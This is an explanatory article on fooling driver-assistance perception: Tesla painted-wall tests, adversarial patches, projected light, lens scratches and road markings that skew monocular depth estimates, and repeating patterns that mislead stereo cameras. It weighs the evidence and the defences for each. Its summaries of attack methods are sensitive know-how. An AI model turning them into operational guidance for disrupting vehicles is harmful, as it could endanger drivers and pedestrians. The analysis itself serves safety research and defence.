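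The disengagement matters more for how people assign blame. ZME Science cites a US road-safety regulator's investigation that found 16 crashes in which Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. Critics suspect that Tesla makes Autopilot do this to avoid liability, which Tesla denies. However, Electrek notes that a crash still counts as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the previous five seconds, so switching off at the last moment would be a poor way to hide one. The software may instead have detected the obstacle too late.

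A better objection is that Rober may have switched Autopilot on too late. Tesla North compared two clips. Autopilot came on at 39 mph in one, but in the crash footage it came on at 42 mph and much closer to the wall. If the car was less than 32 metres from the wall at that point, it could not have stopped in time. Electrek replied that automatic emergency braking, which works without Autopilot, did not react either. This shows that the car had no working backup to stop it from hitting the wall, but it does not show how Autopilot would have performed with a longer approach.

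Rober also used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, criticised the test on his site (brad, 2025). When a reader objected that many older Teslas are still on the road, Templeton answered that nobody should expect Autopilot to handle such a wall, and that Rober should have tested the current state of the art. Templeton's point is fair, because Rober drew a conclusion about "Tesla's optical camera system" in general. FSD also uses cameras, but its software could interpret the same images differently.

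### Kyle Paul's repetitions

Kyle Paul, who makes YouTube videos about Teslas, repeated the test with FSD about a week later. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Paul filmed on a closed course and that a truck supported the wall, so driving through it would have wrecked the car.

Paul first used a Model Y with Hardware 3, the older of the two Tesla computers in the test, running FSD version 12.5.4.2. He had to brake hard in every run because the car's display showed no obstacle. When he then crept forward, the display showed the wall only once the car was almost touching it. Tangermann, in *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, quotes Paul's conclusion that the car would have gone through "with no doubt". Paul could not prove this because he braked early, but by then the car was already too close to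 stop comfortably and still showed no sign of having detected the wall.

He then drove a Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, with Hardware 4 and FSD version 13.2.8. The truck displayed the wall early and stopped without his help. MotorBiscuit describes a second run with the same result.

Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) presented this as a rebuttal of Rober, whose video had not shown which computer or software version his car used. But Paul's older car failed with FSD on throughout, which answers the two strongest objections to Rober's test. Paul's result is also more persuasive because he had no lidar company backing him.

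*Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot* (Thompson, 2025) describes a further test in which Paul compared two Model Ys. The newer one stopped repeatedly, but the older one failed three times, even with more recent software than before. Paul braked in the first run, the car detected the wall from about a foot away in the second, and he let it drive through the wall in the third.

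| Test | Car | Computer | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y | Not shown | Autopilot, version not shown | Drove through |
| Paul, first test | Model Y | Hardware 3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver braked every time |
| Paul, first test | Cybertruck | Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped every time |
| Paul, second test | 2022 Model Y | Hardware 3 | FSD 12.6.1 | Failed three times, driving through once |
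| Paul, second test | 2024 Model Y | Hardware 4 | FSD 13.2 | Stopped every time |

### How a painted wall moves in the image

The older cars failed even though they had the information needed to detect the wall. A stationary point moves outward in the image at speed xV/Z, where Z is its true distance. For a painted point, Z is the distance to the wall, however far away the scenery looks.

Suppose the wall is 40 metres ahead and a painted tree appears 100 pixels from the centre of the camera image. If the car is travelling at 17.9 metres per second, the painted tree moves outward in the image at 100 × 17.9 / 40 = 45 pixels per second. A real tree at the same place in the image, but 400 metres away, would move at 4.5 pixels per second.

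The car has to react before it is 32 metres from the wall, which leaves it 8 metres, or 0.45 seconds. In that time the painted tree moves from 100 to 125 pixels from the centre, while the real one would move by 2 pixels. Software can easily measure this difference. The evidence starts to build up earlier. When the wall is 80 metres away, a painted point 100 pixels from the centre moves at 22 pixels per second, and the car has 2.7 seconds left before it must react.

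Some parts of the picture, including the road itself, give much weaker evidence. A point 5 pixels from the centre, where the painted road disappears into the distance, moves at about 2 pixels per second. At the foot of the wall, the picture shows asphalt that would lie just beyond it, so the painted asphalt moves at almost the same speed as real asphalt would. Solid lane lines give little evidence at any distance, because in an accurate picture they run towards the centre of expansion. As the wall gets closer, they stretch along their own length and appear not to move. A system that judges the way ahead mainly from lane lines and road surface could therefore miss the wall, even though the trees beside the painted road are moving ten times too fast.

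Training may explain why software would ignore the trees. In ordinary driving, a surface that looks like distant road nearly always is distant road, so a network can learn to rely on appearance. Its training data would include few examples of how to respond when appearance and motion conflict. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take access to Tesla's network.

Context offers other clues, such as the edges of the wall or a shadow falling across what should be open air. Paul noticed that the Model Y began to detect its own shadow on the wall as he crept forward, but at 40 mph that clue would have come far too late.

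### Why the newer cars may have stopped

Paul's two tests include at least five runs with Hardware 3, all failures, and at least four with Hardware 4, all successes. If the type of car made no difference, the four successes in nine runs would all fall to Hardware 4 cars only once in 126 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the runs are weak evidence of how reliable the newer cars are, because a car that failed half the time would still stop four times in a row once in 16 attempts. The runs also used the same few cars repeatedly, so they provide less evidence than nine separate tests would.

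The runs also don't identify the cause, because the newer cars had later software, a faster computer and sharper cameras. Not Tesla App's *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video* notes that version 13 could also process the video at full resolution, and suggests that this may have made the difference. Sharper images could help by revealing the picture's texture or the wall's edges, but they were probably not essential for detecting the picture's motion. With half as many pixels across the same view, the painted tree would still move at 22 pixels per second and the real one at about 2.

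MotorBiscuit points out that the Cybertruck made its runs in the evening, when the wall's daylight colours no longer matched the surroundings. The truck may therefore have stopped because the picture looked wrong, not because it had measured the distance. If so, a better-matched picture might still have fooled it. Fading light is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the newer car apparently went first in Paul's second test. That test also removed the difference between a pickup and a Model Y, but the software, computer and cameras still all changed at once.

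To separate these causes, a tester could run old and new software on the same car, in front of the same wall and in the same light. A 2026 test reported by InsideEVs made a similar comparison, using a dummy that the tester pulled into the road as cars approached at 23 mph. A Hardware 3 car with version 12.6.4 took 1.065 seconds to react, while another with a newer version, v14 Lite, took about 0.67 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 4 metres in the time saved, and the improvement required no new computer or cameras. However, a dummy looks like a person, so the result doesn't show that the newer software is better at detecting a disguised object.

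S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that Tesla has since updated its newer cars too, releasing version 14.3 for Hardware 4. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results of a painted-wall test on version 14 or later, with either Hardware 3 or Hardware 4. A Hardware 3 car running v14 Lite would be the most informative to test, because if it stopped for the wall, new software alone would be enough to make an older car stop.

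There is some reason to doubt that it would. In August 2026, *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping* (Lambert, 2026) reported an owner's account of a Hardware 3 car that drove over a log at 32 mph while running version 14.1 Lite. This is one incident, and a log low on the road is a different problem from a wall across it. But the car did not stop for an object that nobody had disguised.

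## Attacks on distance estimated from a single image

The painted wall fooled a complete driving system, so it is hard to tell which part of the software failed. Researchers have also separately studied one likely weak point, the network that estimates distance from a single image. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) calls such estimates a core component of perception in Tesla's production cars. Tesla now uses an end-to-end network, so it is less clear how much its software still depends on these estimates.

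### What a depth network learns

A monocular depth network predicts a distance for every pixel of one image. MonoDepth, an influential network from 2017, learned to do this from pairs of images taken by two cameras side by side. The training program used the predicted depth to reconstruct one camera's view from the other's, and the loss measured how much the reconstruction differed from the real image. When the network runs in a car, there is no second camera, so its predictions depend entirely on the regularities it learned in training.

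Two regularities could help on a road. One is an object's usual height, which the network can compare with its height in the image. The other is the point where the object touches the road. If the camera is at height Y and this point appears y pixels below the horizon, then

Z = fY/y.

For the camera in the projected-pedestrian example, y is 70 pixels for a car 20 metres ahead.

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested which cue MonoDepth used to estimate distance. They cut cars out of street photographs and pasted them into others, at positions and sizes that matched one to three times the original distance. When position and size both changed, the estimates were close to correct. When only the position changed, they were slightly too large and more scattered. When only the size changed and the wheels stayed at the same height in the image,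 the estimate stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size.

An object's vertical position in the image is a reliable cue to its distance only if the road is flat and the network accounts for the camera's tilt. MonoDepth corrected for 60% to 71% of a change in tilt. Suppose the car's nose dips enough to move the horizon by 10 pixels, and the network corrects for only 7 of them. Its distance estimate would shift by less than a metre for an object 20 metres away, but by 7 to 9 metres for one 60 metres away.

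The network also has to find where an object meets the road. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Adding a dark shadow under each made both appear, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. A plain black triangle also appeared as an obstacle, at a distance that matched its lowest point.

These experiments covered one network and one dataset, and depth networks have improved since. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes how Depth Anything, a widely used model, learned to handle unfamiliar scenes from a huge training set rather than through a new architecture. However, *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025) notes that such models mostly produce relative depth, which has no scale in metres, and that those that estimate depth in metres are less precise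 than measuring instruments.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also provide some evidence about which cues newer models use. In *Beware of Road Markings*, they examined eight models, five of them transformers (a newer type of network that can relate distant parts of an image), and calculated which pixels, if changed slightly, would most alter the estimated distance of a chosen object. All eight models were sensitive to the road near the object. This would be expected if they rely on the point where the object touches the road, but they may also be using the width of the road to judge distance.

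*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also puts an object's size and vertical position in conflict with its true depth, using rendered scenes where each can vary separately. It tests vision-language models, so its results may not apply to a car's depth network.

### Patches, road markings and ordinary objects

An attacker can exploit a learned cue by altering it without moving the object. If the point where a car touches the road appeared 50 pixels below the horizon instead of 70, the formula would place the car at 28 metres instead of 20. Most attacks are less direct and use a program to search for the pattern that changes the estimate most.

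Early printed patches, such as those in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020), changed the estimated depth only around the patch. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, wanted a small patch to make a whole vehicle seem farther away. They had full access to the model, and adjusted the patch to minimise

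the average of 1/D² over all the object's pixels,

where D is the estimated distance. This average falls towards zero as the object seems to recede. They repeated the calculation over many scenes, sizes and lighting conditions, and disguised the pattern as dirt or rust.

The patch covered a ninth of the vehicle's rear. In 100 composite street scenes with the vehicle 7 metres away, it caused average errors of 6.3 to 16.8 metres in three depth networks. The error depended heavily on the patch's position, and a patch of the same size in the least sensitive place caused an error of only 3.2 metres on one network. In tests with a real vehicle on three routes, the mean error was 7.77 metres with the patch and 0.64 metres without it. Cheng and colleagues ran the network on video from these drives, so they measured the depth error but not how a car would respond to it.

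*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) replaced the patch with a texture for the vehicle's surface, so that the attack would work from more viewpoints. It reports errors of over 10 metres in tests on physical vehicle models.

A pattern on one vehicle affects only the estimate for that vehicle. Liu and colleagues instead put theirs on the road, disguised as a road marking, where it can change the estimated distance of any obstacle that appears beyond it. They chose the road because the models they examined were so sensitive to it. This attack also requires full knowledge of the model. In tests on composite images and in real scenes, the mean relative shift was about 1.5 across the eight models. Liu and colleagues give no figure in metres, but if this is the change divided by the original estimate, a pedestrian at 10 metres would seem to be about 25 metres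 away. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, disguised road patches as manhole covers and report a relative error of 43%, or 8.6 metres for an object at 20 metres.

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary objects, such as a ladder or a clump of grass, instead of a printed pattern. They placed these beside the road so that the network would associate them with something at a different distance. The attack exploits perspective cues, meaning the way lines converge and textures change with distance. In one scene, a ladder made a faraway tree seem almost as close as the ladder. The attacker needs the camera's parameters and the model's depth maps, but no knowledge of the model's internals. A program tries positions for the object in a digital copy of the scene and keeps those that change the depth map most.

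The average error in estimated distance was 14.75 metres in composite scenes and 10.14 metres in 200 real ones. When Zheng and colleagues applied scenes designed for one network to two others, the error fell by only 2 to 3 metres. However, the search maximises the change in either direction, so the attacker cannot choose whether the target seems nearer or farther. The averages also include trees and buildings, and a 20-metre error for a distant tree may matter less than a 7-metre error for the car in front. The median error for vehicles in composite scenes was 11.18 metres.

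### Light tuned on a real object

Projected patterns are harder to design than printed ones, because a projector can brighten a surface but not darken it, and fine detail blurs. Wen, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCloak*, dealt with the blurring by simplifying their pattern for vehicles to shades of grey. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, instead tested every candidate pattern on the real object. Their program repeats four steps:

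1. Project a batch of patterns onto the object, one at a time.
2. Photograph the scene under each pattern and run the depth network on the photograph.
3. Compare each depth map with one of the same scene without the object.
4. Use the patterns that came closest to generate the next batch.

A pattern designed in a simulator made half of a locker disappear from the simulated depth map, but had much less effect when projected onto the real locker.

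Kusakabe and colleagues measured how much of an object remained with a presence rate, which is 1 if the object keeps its original depth and 0 if it has the depth of the background. The rate was 0.312 in their attack on the small version of Depth Anything V2, released in 2024. The estimated surface had therefore moved, on average, about 69% of the way from the object to the background, although the object's edges remained. This is good evidence that attacks using light can work on a fairly recent depth model as well as the older ones used in most of this research.

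This experiment is weak evidence about roads, however. The scene was a one-twelfth-scale model of a room, and the light was plainly visible. The search against Depth Anything V2 ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or about 54,000 trials, and needed the network's depth map after each trial. An attacker could perhaps run the search on a substitute model, but the pattern would also have to keep working as the car approached.

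*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents printed patches that stay harmless until coloured light falls on them or a particular object stands nearby. Once triggered, a patch can make an obstacle seem nearer or farther, among other effects. Someone who tested such a patch without its trigger could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### A scratch on the lens

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one particular car, whereas a patch or projection affects any vulnerable car that passes it. The attacker makes a small scratch on the car's camera lens or its protective cover. The scratch looks like ordinary wear and usually has almost no effect. But when a compact bright light, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection on a car body, shines through it, the scratch scatters the light into a long streak across the image. The depth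 network treats the streak as part of the scene. If the light comes from the vehicle whose distance is being estimated, the streak also follows that vehicle from frame to frame.

The attacker needs access to the car only once, but can't adjust the scratch afterwards. He et al. therefore used a computer model to search for scratches that would work over a whole sequence of frames. The search required approximate knowledge of the camera and the output of a substitute depth model, but not the model's internals.

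They first added simulated streaks to recorded drives. In the strongest cases, vehicles seemed on average 32% closer or 36% farther away. Random scratches changed the estimates by only 0.6% to 7.8% on average, so accidental damage is probably a much smaller problem. The optimised scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect in scenes with vehicles that the search had not used.

For a physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover, and recorded an SUV driving towards them. They had no separate measurement of the true distance, so they used the clean camera's estimate as the reference. The attack worked best when the SUV was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest daytime case, a vehicle at about 20 metres seemed to be at 26. Overall, the attack shifted the estimated distance by about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres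 at night. When the SUV's lights were off at night, the average change was 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for another, which is good evidence that the light triggered the error.

The attack fails if many other lights produce streaks that cover the target. He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have their forward camera, or systems that combine a camera with lidar.

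### From a wrong distance to a late stop

To locate vehicles in three dimensions, software can turn a depth map into a cloud of points called pseudo-lidar. A pixel that is u pixels to the right of the image centre and has an estimated distance Z becomes a point

X = uZ/f

metres to the right. With f at 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 7 metres away covers 257 pixels. If a patch makes the whole rear seem 24 metres away, those pixels spread over 6.2 metres, more than three times the car's real width. If the error varies across the rear, the points form a distorted surface.

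A detector that has learned the shapes of real cars may not recognise a car whose shape is distorted by errors in estimated distance. Cheng and colleagues tested this with PointPillars, a model that finds objects in point clouds. In their composite scenes, it detected every vehicle without the patch but missed 93% to 98% of them with it. In the road tests, the patch reduced the detection rate from 90.70% of frames to 5.16%. A planner that depends on this detector would not brake for a vehicle it missed.

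Smaller errors can delay braking. Suppose the car in the painted-wall example, which needs 32 metres to stop, overestimates every distance by 30%. If it starts braking when an obstacle seems to be 32 metres away, the obstacle is really 24.6 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The error from a real attack would be less regular, since the effect of a scratch, for example, varies with distance. If the car underestimates the distance, it may brake too early or for no reason.

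Zheng and colleagues tested how such errors affect Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. Their roadside objects caused abrupt braking in 55.0% of cases and improper lane changes in 63.4%. With traffic present, the car had a 42.4% chance of hitting another vehicle or a pedestrian. None of this happened without the objects. The system used a camera-based 3D detector, so the rates may not apply to a car with lidar.

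### Filters and retraining

Cheng and colleagues tried five simple image filters, including compression and added noise. Four left an error of more than 5 metres. The fifth, a median blur, weakened the attack but also made the estimates much worse when there was no attack. The table gives results for other defences. The first two rows are for roadside objects and the rest are for scratches at night.

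| Defence | Tested by | Error caused without defence | Error caused with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked images | Zheng and colleagues | 14.75 m | 13.87 m |
| Training with the object in only one of two frames | Zheng and colleagues | 14.75 m | 12.33 m |
| Flare removal | He and colleagues | 23.0% farther | 19.6–21.5% farther |
| Contrast enhancement | He and colleagues | 32.4% closer | 37.8% closer |
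| Training on scratched images | He and colleagues | 32.4% closer | 33.5% closer |

Placing the object in only one of two successive training frames helps because a network that sees it in both can learn a distance that is consistent but wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that retraining helped so little because their 100 examples could not cover every possible placement. He and colleagues let the attacker design a new scratch against the retrained model, which is a fairer test of a defence that attackers may know about. Retraining also increased the model's average error at night, when there was no attack, from 13.9% to 19.8%.

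Flare removal worked better by day, when it eliminated more than half of the shift. But one of the two programs also erased real headlights. Both programs also raised the processing time per frame, from 14.6 milliseconds to about 50 with one and 170 with the other. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably needs to inspect the camera's optics instead of trying to repair the depth estimate.

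### Why estimated depth cannot confirm an object

Estimated depth may look like a useful check on an object detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian and the depth map shows an upright surface in the same place, two models agree. But this agreement is strong evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes. Let d be the probability that a fake fools the detector, and c the probability that a fake which has fooled the detector also fools the depth network. The fake passes both with probability

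d × c.

Of the fakes that fool the detector, a fraction c also get past the depth check. If c is 0.1, the check stops 90% of them. If the features that make a picture look like a person also make the depth network show a standing figure, c is close to 1 and the check stops almost none.

The shapes that van Dijk and de Croon pasted into photographs suggest that c could be high. MonoDepth gave the black triangle a distance based on its lower edge, although the triangle was only a patch of pixels. A pedestrian projected onto the road also has a lower edge, so a depth network could plausibly estimate depth as if a person were standing there, even if the attacker never considered depth.

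He and colleagues found that an attack designed for one kind of model can also cause errors in another. Scratches designed to fool depth networks made three 3D detectors miss 13% to 52% of the vehicles they had previously detected at night. Scratches designed to fool the detectors shifted the depth networks' estimates by up to 15.6%.

Estimated depth can still help to detect attacks. An attack that hides a vehicle from an object detector may leave the vehicle's estimated depth unchanged, in which case the depth map would still show something blocking the lane. To prevent this, the attacker has to fool both the detector and the depth model.

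An object's apparent size can expose some false distances, because a depth network may ignore it, as MonoDepth did. If a detector labels an object 257 pixels wide as a car and the depth network places it 24 metres away, the car would have to be 6.2 metres wide, which is impossible. He et al. suggest that 3D detectors resist scratches better partly because they use typical sizes for each class. The detectors' estimates shifted by at most 8.5% on average. But a life-size picture of a pedestrian would pass a size check.

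Stronger confirmation requires a separate measurement, such as an object's movement between frames or the delay of a lidar pulse. Even a few measured points can help set the scale. *Depth Anything with Any Prior* uses a learned depth map to fill the gaps in accurate but incomplete distance measurements, although the method was designed for accuracy, not security. A second camera also adds a real measurement, but a scratched cover on one side of a stereo camera made a surface 21 metres away appear to be 2 metres away.

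## Repeating patterns that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera avoids some weaknesses of estimating depth from a single image, but only if its software matches the right points in the two images. If the software pairs a fence post in one image with the neighbouring post in the other, it calculates a precise but wrong distance.

### How software matches two images

Engineers first calibrate the cameras by measuring their lenses and relative positions. The software uses these measurements to warp the images so that any point in the scene appears on the same row in both. It then only has to search along that row to match a point.

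For a small window of pixels at position x in the left image, the software tries a range of disparities. For each disparity d, it compares the window with the one at x − d in the right image and calculates a matching cost, C(x, d), which is low when the two windows look alike. It then chooses

d* = the value of d with the lowest C(x, d).

Block matching (BM), a classical algorithm, makes this choice separately for each window. Semi-global block matching (SGBM) also favours disparities that vary smoothly between neighbours, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Most stereo networks similarly score many disparities and smooth the result, but they compare learned features instead of raw brightness.

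### One pattern, several distances

Suppose the cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and are 12 centimetres apart, and a striped board stands 10 metres away. Its disparity is 700 × 0.12 / 10 = 8.4 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels in the image, a window on the board matches equally well 4 pixels to either side of the correct position. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this ambiguity as

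C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where s is the spacing of the pattern in pixels and n is any whole number. For the striped board, the possible matches are:

| n | Disparity | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4 pixels | 210 m |
| −1 | 4.4 pixels | 19.1 m |
| 0 (correct) | 8.4 pixels | 10 m |
| 1 | 12.4 pixels | 6.8 m |
| 2 | 16.4 pixels | 5.1 m |

Because distance is inversely proportional to disparity, underestimating disparity by 4 pixels adds 9.1 metres to the estimated distance, while overestimating it by 4 pixels removes only 3.2 metres.

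Engineers have long known about this problem, and textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) cover it. In the manual for EyeSight, its stereo-camera driver-assistance system, Subaru warns about obstacles such as fences, walls and shutters with a uniform pattern (manuals.online). RealSense, a maker of stereo cameras, lists poles, vertical blinds and small floor tiles as causes of false depth and offers guidance on correcting it.

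### From a chance error to a controlled one

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns, without machine learning, to control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. This control makes the attack more useful than the random errors one would expect if noise decided between equally good matches. The paper traces the weakness to calibration and to the way cameras sample a scene in pixels.

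Sampling can favour a wrong match, as a small change to the example shows. BM and SGBM first compare whole-pixel disparities, then refine the best one to a fraction of a pixel. The correct disparity is 8.4 pixels, so the stripes are slightly misaligned at both 8 and 9 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 3.6 pixels, they line up exactly at the next repeat, 12 pixels. This wrong match scores better than the correct one, so the software places the board at 84 / 12 = 7 metres. Calibration could have a similar effect because it warps the images, which blends neighbouring pixels and may alter fine stripes differently in each image.

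An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), also controlled the false distance. It shone lights at the cameras so that the software paired two different lights as one object, creating an obstacle that was not there. It worked reliably only in dim surroundings. The 2026 attack instead changes the apparent distance of a real obstacle.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested BM and SGBM, three stereo networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch), a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Small matching errors are enough to cause such large shifts. With the cameras in the example, an error of 5.6 pixels makes an obstacle at 10 metres appear to be at 30, and an error of 6.3 pixels makes one at 20 metres appear to be at 8.

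*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. Half a second is about 15 frames at 30 frames per second, so requiring an obstacle to persist for several frames would not necessarily prevent the braking. The team also showed that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA driving simulator.

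These results are stronger evidence for needless braking than for collisions. Making a vehicle seem 20 metres farther away is potentially more dangerous, because an approaching car may brake too late, but the 20-metre error was measured on a camera, not in a test of how a car would respond. The named cameras are also general-purpose products, so the tests do not show how EyeSight or another carmaker's system would perform.

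Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the error can also occur without an attacker, for example at a fence. So carmakers have a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely.

### Two kinds of patch against stereo networks

Xing and colleagues found that a patch of plain repeated texture was surprisingly ineffective. When they inserted one into street images at a distance of 7 metres, the network RAFT-Stereo estimated 7.1 metres. Adding regular blank gaps between the repeated pieces raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. A likely explanation is that the border of a plain patch has only one good match, and the network spreads the correct disparity inwards from there unless gaps interrupt it.

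This result may be compatible with the success of simple patterns in *Illusion of Depth*, although the two seem to conflict. Xing and colleagues ran this comparison on one network, and a pattern that has no effect at one spacing may exploit the pixel grid at another.

Their full attack, DepthVanish, is a white-box method that optimises the texture and the gaps together to push the patch's disparity towards zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance. On KITTI, a collection of street images, DeepPruner placed 97% of the patch's pixels much too far away and STTR 92%, but PSMNet only 55%. Patches based on two earlier digital attacks reached 2% to 8% across the five networks tested.

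*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PatchHunter, which searches about 44,000 combinations of visual features, such as shape, texture, brightness and repetition, instead of adjusting individual pixels. A learning program tries a combination, measures how much the resulting patch disturbs the estimated disparity, and uses the score to choose the next one. The attacker needs only the network's output, or a substitute network if they can't access the target.

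Liu and colleagues searched separately against nine networks, and the best patches corrupted 62% to 90% of their own pixels. They write that all nine patterns share dense cut-out holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, but their own results show holes in seven, repetition in eight and fully sharp edges in eight. The patterns are still very similar, which may explain why the patches transferred well between networks. When patches made for one network were tested on another, more than half of the patch's pixels were wrong in 60% of the 72 pairings. With pixel-by-pixel optimisation, fewer than a tenth of the pixels were wrong in at least 85% of pairings.

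| | DepthVanish | PatchHunter |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Optimises texture and gaps pixel by pixel | Searches combinations of visual features |
| Knowledge assumed | Full access to one network, then transfer to others | The target's output, or only a substitute network |
| Physical test | Phone photographs and a RealSense D435i camera | Ground vehicle with two industrial cameras, approaching from 10 m to 2 m |
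| Physical result | Patch appeared farther away, but less so than in digital tests | 22% of the patch's pixels wrong at 8–10 m, 91% at 2–4 m |

For the phone test, Xing and colleagues took the left and right pictures one after the other. They attribute the weaker effect to this and to changes in lighting. The RealSense camera takes both pictures at once, which makes it a better test. The patch disturbed its depth map from several angles, but Xing and colleagues show only example images for this result and don't give an average error in metres.

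In PatchHunter's physical test, a pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For cameras 30 centimetres apart, as on the test vehicle, and an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, that could be an error of only about 15 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres, but it would be at least a metre at 9 metres. The 91% error rate at close range therefore does not necessarily mean large errors in distance. The 22% at 8–10 metres matters more for hiding an obstacle, since a car travelling at 36 km/h needs over 8 metres just to brake.

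The reference distances also have a weakness. The vehicle had no lidar, so Liu and colleagues digitally painted over the patches in plain colours and used the same network's estimates for the altered images as the reference. The physical test also didn't include unfamiliar models, because both of its networks were among the nine that had guided the choice of features.

*Cheating Stereo Matching* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent attack that covers the whole object with a camouflage texture instead of adding a patch. The texture makes the object blend into its background in the estimated depth, and it works from many viewpoints.

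### Rejecting an ambiguous match

The matching costs themselves can warn of a repeating pattern. A common test compares the best match with its closest rival. If C₁ is the lowest cost and C₂ is the lowest at a clearly different disparity, the software accepts the match only when

C₂ > (1 + m)C₁,

where m is a safety margin, such as 0.15. For the striped board, C₁ and C₂ are almost equal, so the software reports no distance there. This is safer than reporting a wrong one, but the planner must not treat the resulting hole in the depth map as free road. If it did, an attacker could hide an obstacle simply by covering it with stripes. If the car braked for every hole, it might stop for harmless fences and blank walls.

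The test can also fail when sampling gives a wrong match a clearly lower matching cost than the correct one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences did not stop their attack. Their defence uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths as they arise. According to the University of Florida, the classical algorithms and the networks needed different changes, and the team tested its approach in simulation and with a real vehicle.

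Another remedy is to make each part of a surface look different from the rest. Intel RealSense's *WhitePaper on Projectors for RealSense D4xx 1.0* (2019) describes a projector that overlays the scene with a semi-random infrared texture, mainly to help with blank indoor walls. The D435 camera has this projector, and the attacks disturbed both the D435 and the closely related D435i. Sunlight would probably overwhelm the texture outdoors.

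Retraining helps mainly against patterns the network has been trained on. Liu and colleagues retrained three networks on patches with holes, repetition and sharp edges. The old patches then corrupted at most about 5% of their pixels. New searches against the retrained networks found patches that corrupted 28% to 34% of their pixels, which is well below the original rates but still substantial.

### Checking stereo against other cameras, motion and context

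A third camera could resolve the ambiguity. Suppose it forms a second pair with one of the first two cameras, 20 centimetres apart. In this pair, the striped board has a disparity of 14 pixels, and an error of one repeat gives a distance of 7.8 or 14 metres, compared with 6.8 or 19.1 metres in the first pair. Only the correct distance, 10 metres, fits both pairs. PatchHunter worked in simulation with several camera spacings, but Liu and colleagues tested each spacing separately and did not compare the distances measured with different spacings.

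The car's own motion provides a cheaper check, at least for stationary obstacles. As the car approaches the board, the spacing between the stripes in the image grows at the same rate as the disparity. If the software is always wrong by one repeat, it therefore always places the board at 68% of its true distance. A car that drives 5 metres towards the board would measure an approach of only 3.4 metres, which is impossible for a stationary object.

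If the stripes are on a moving vehicle, the car cannot use this test, because the vehicle could really be pulling away. Optical flow would not reveal the error either, because the stereo distance and closing speed are wrong by the same factor and so give the correct time to contact.

Switching on a projected pattern can also make the estimated distance change suddenly. If it jumps from 10 metres to 6.8 between two frames, the obstacle appears to have moved at almost 100 metres per second. Xing and colleagues suggest flagging sudden or physically implausible changes like this for a second check. A printed pattern that is in place from the start would not cause such a jump.

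Context can help decide which distance to trust. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected about 200,000 images of visual illusions, such as flat artworks that look three-dimensional, and found that the illusions caused errors in both single-image and stereo methods. They use common-sense knowledge from a vision-language model to choose between the two estimates. This could also help with stripes, because single-image depth does not rely on matching and so avoids the same ambiguity. But an attacker might add a patch that misleads the single-image network as well.

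The car could also check an object's shape. In the Florida driving test, only part of the vehicle seemed to move closer, as if a piece of its rear stuck out into the road. A car's bodywork does not stick out like that, but a ladder on a roof rack might, so the software would need more evidence before ignoring the closer surface.

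## What lidar and radar add, and how combined sensors are attacked

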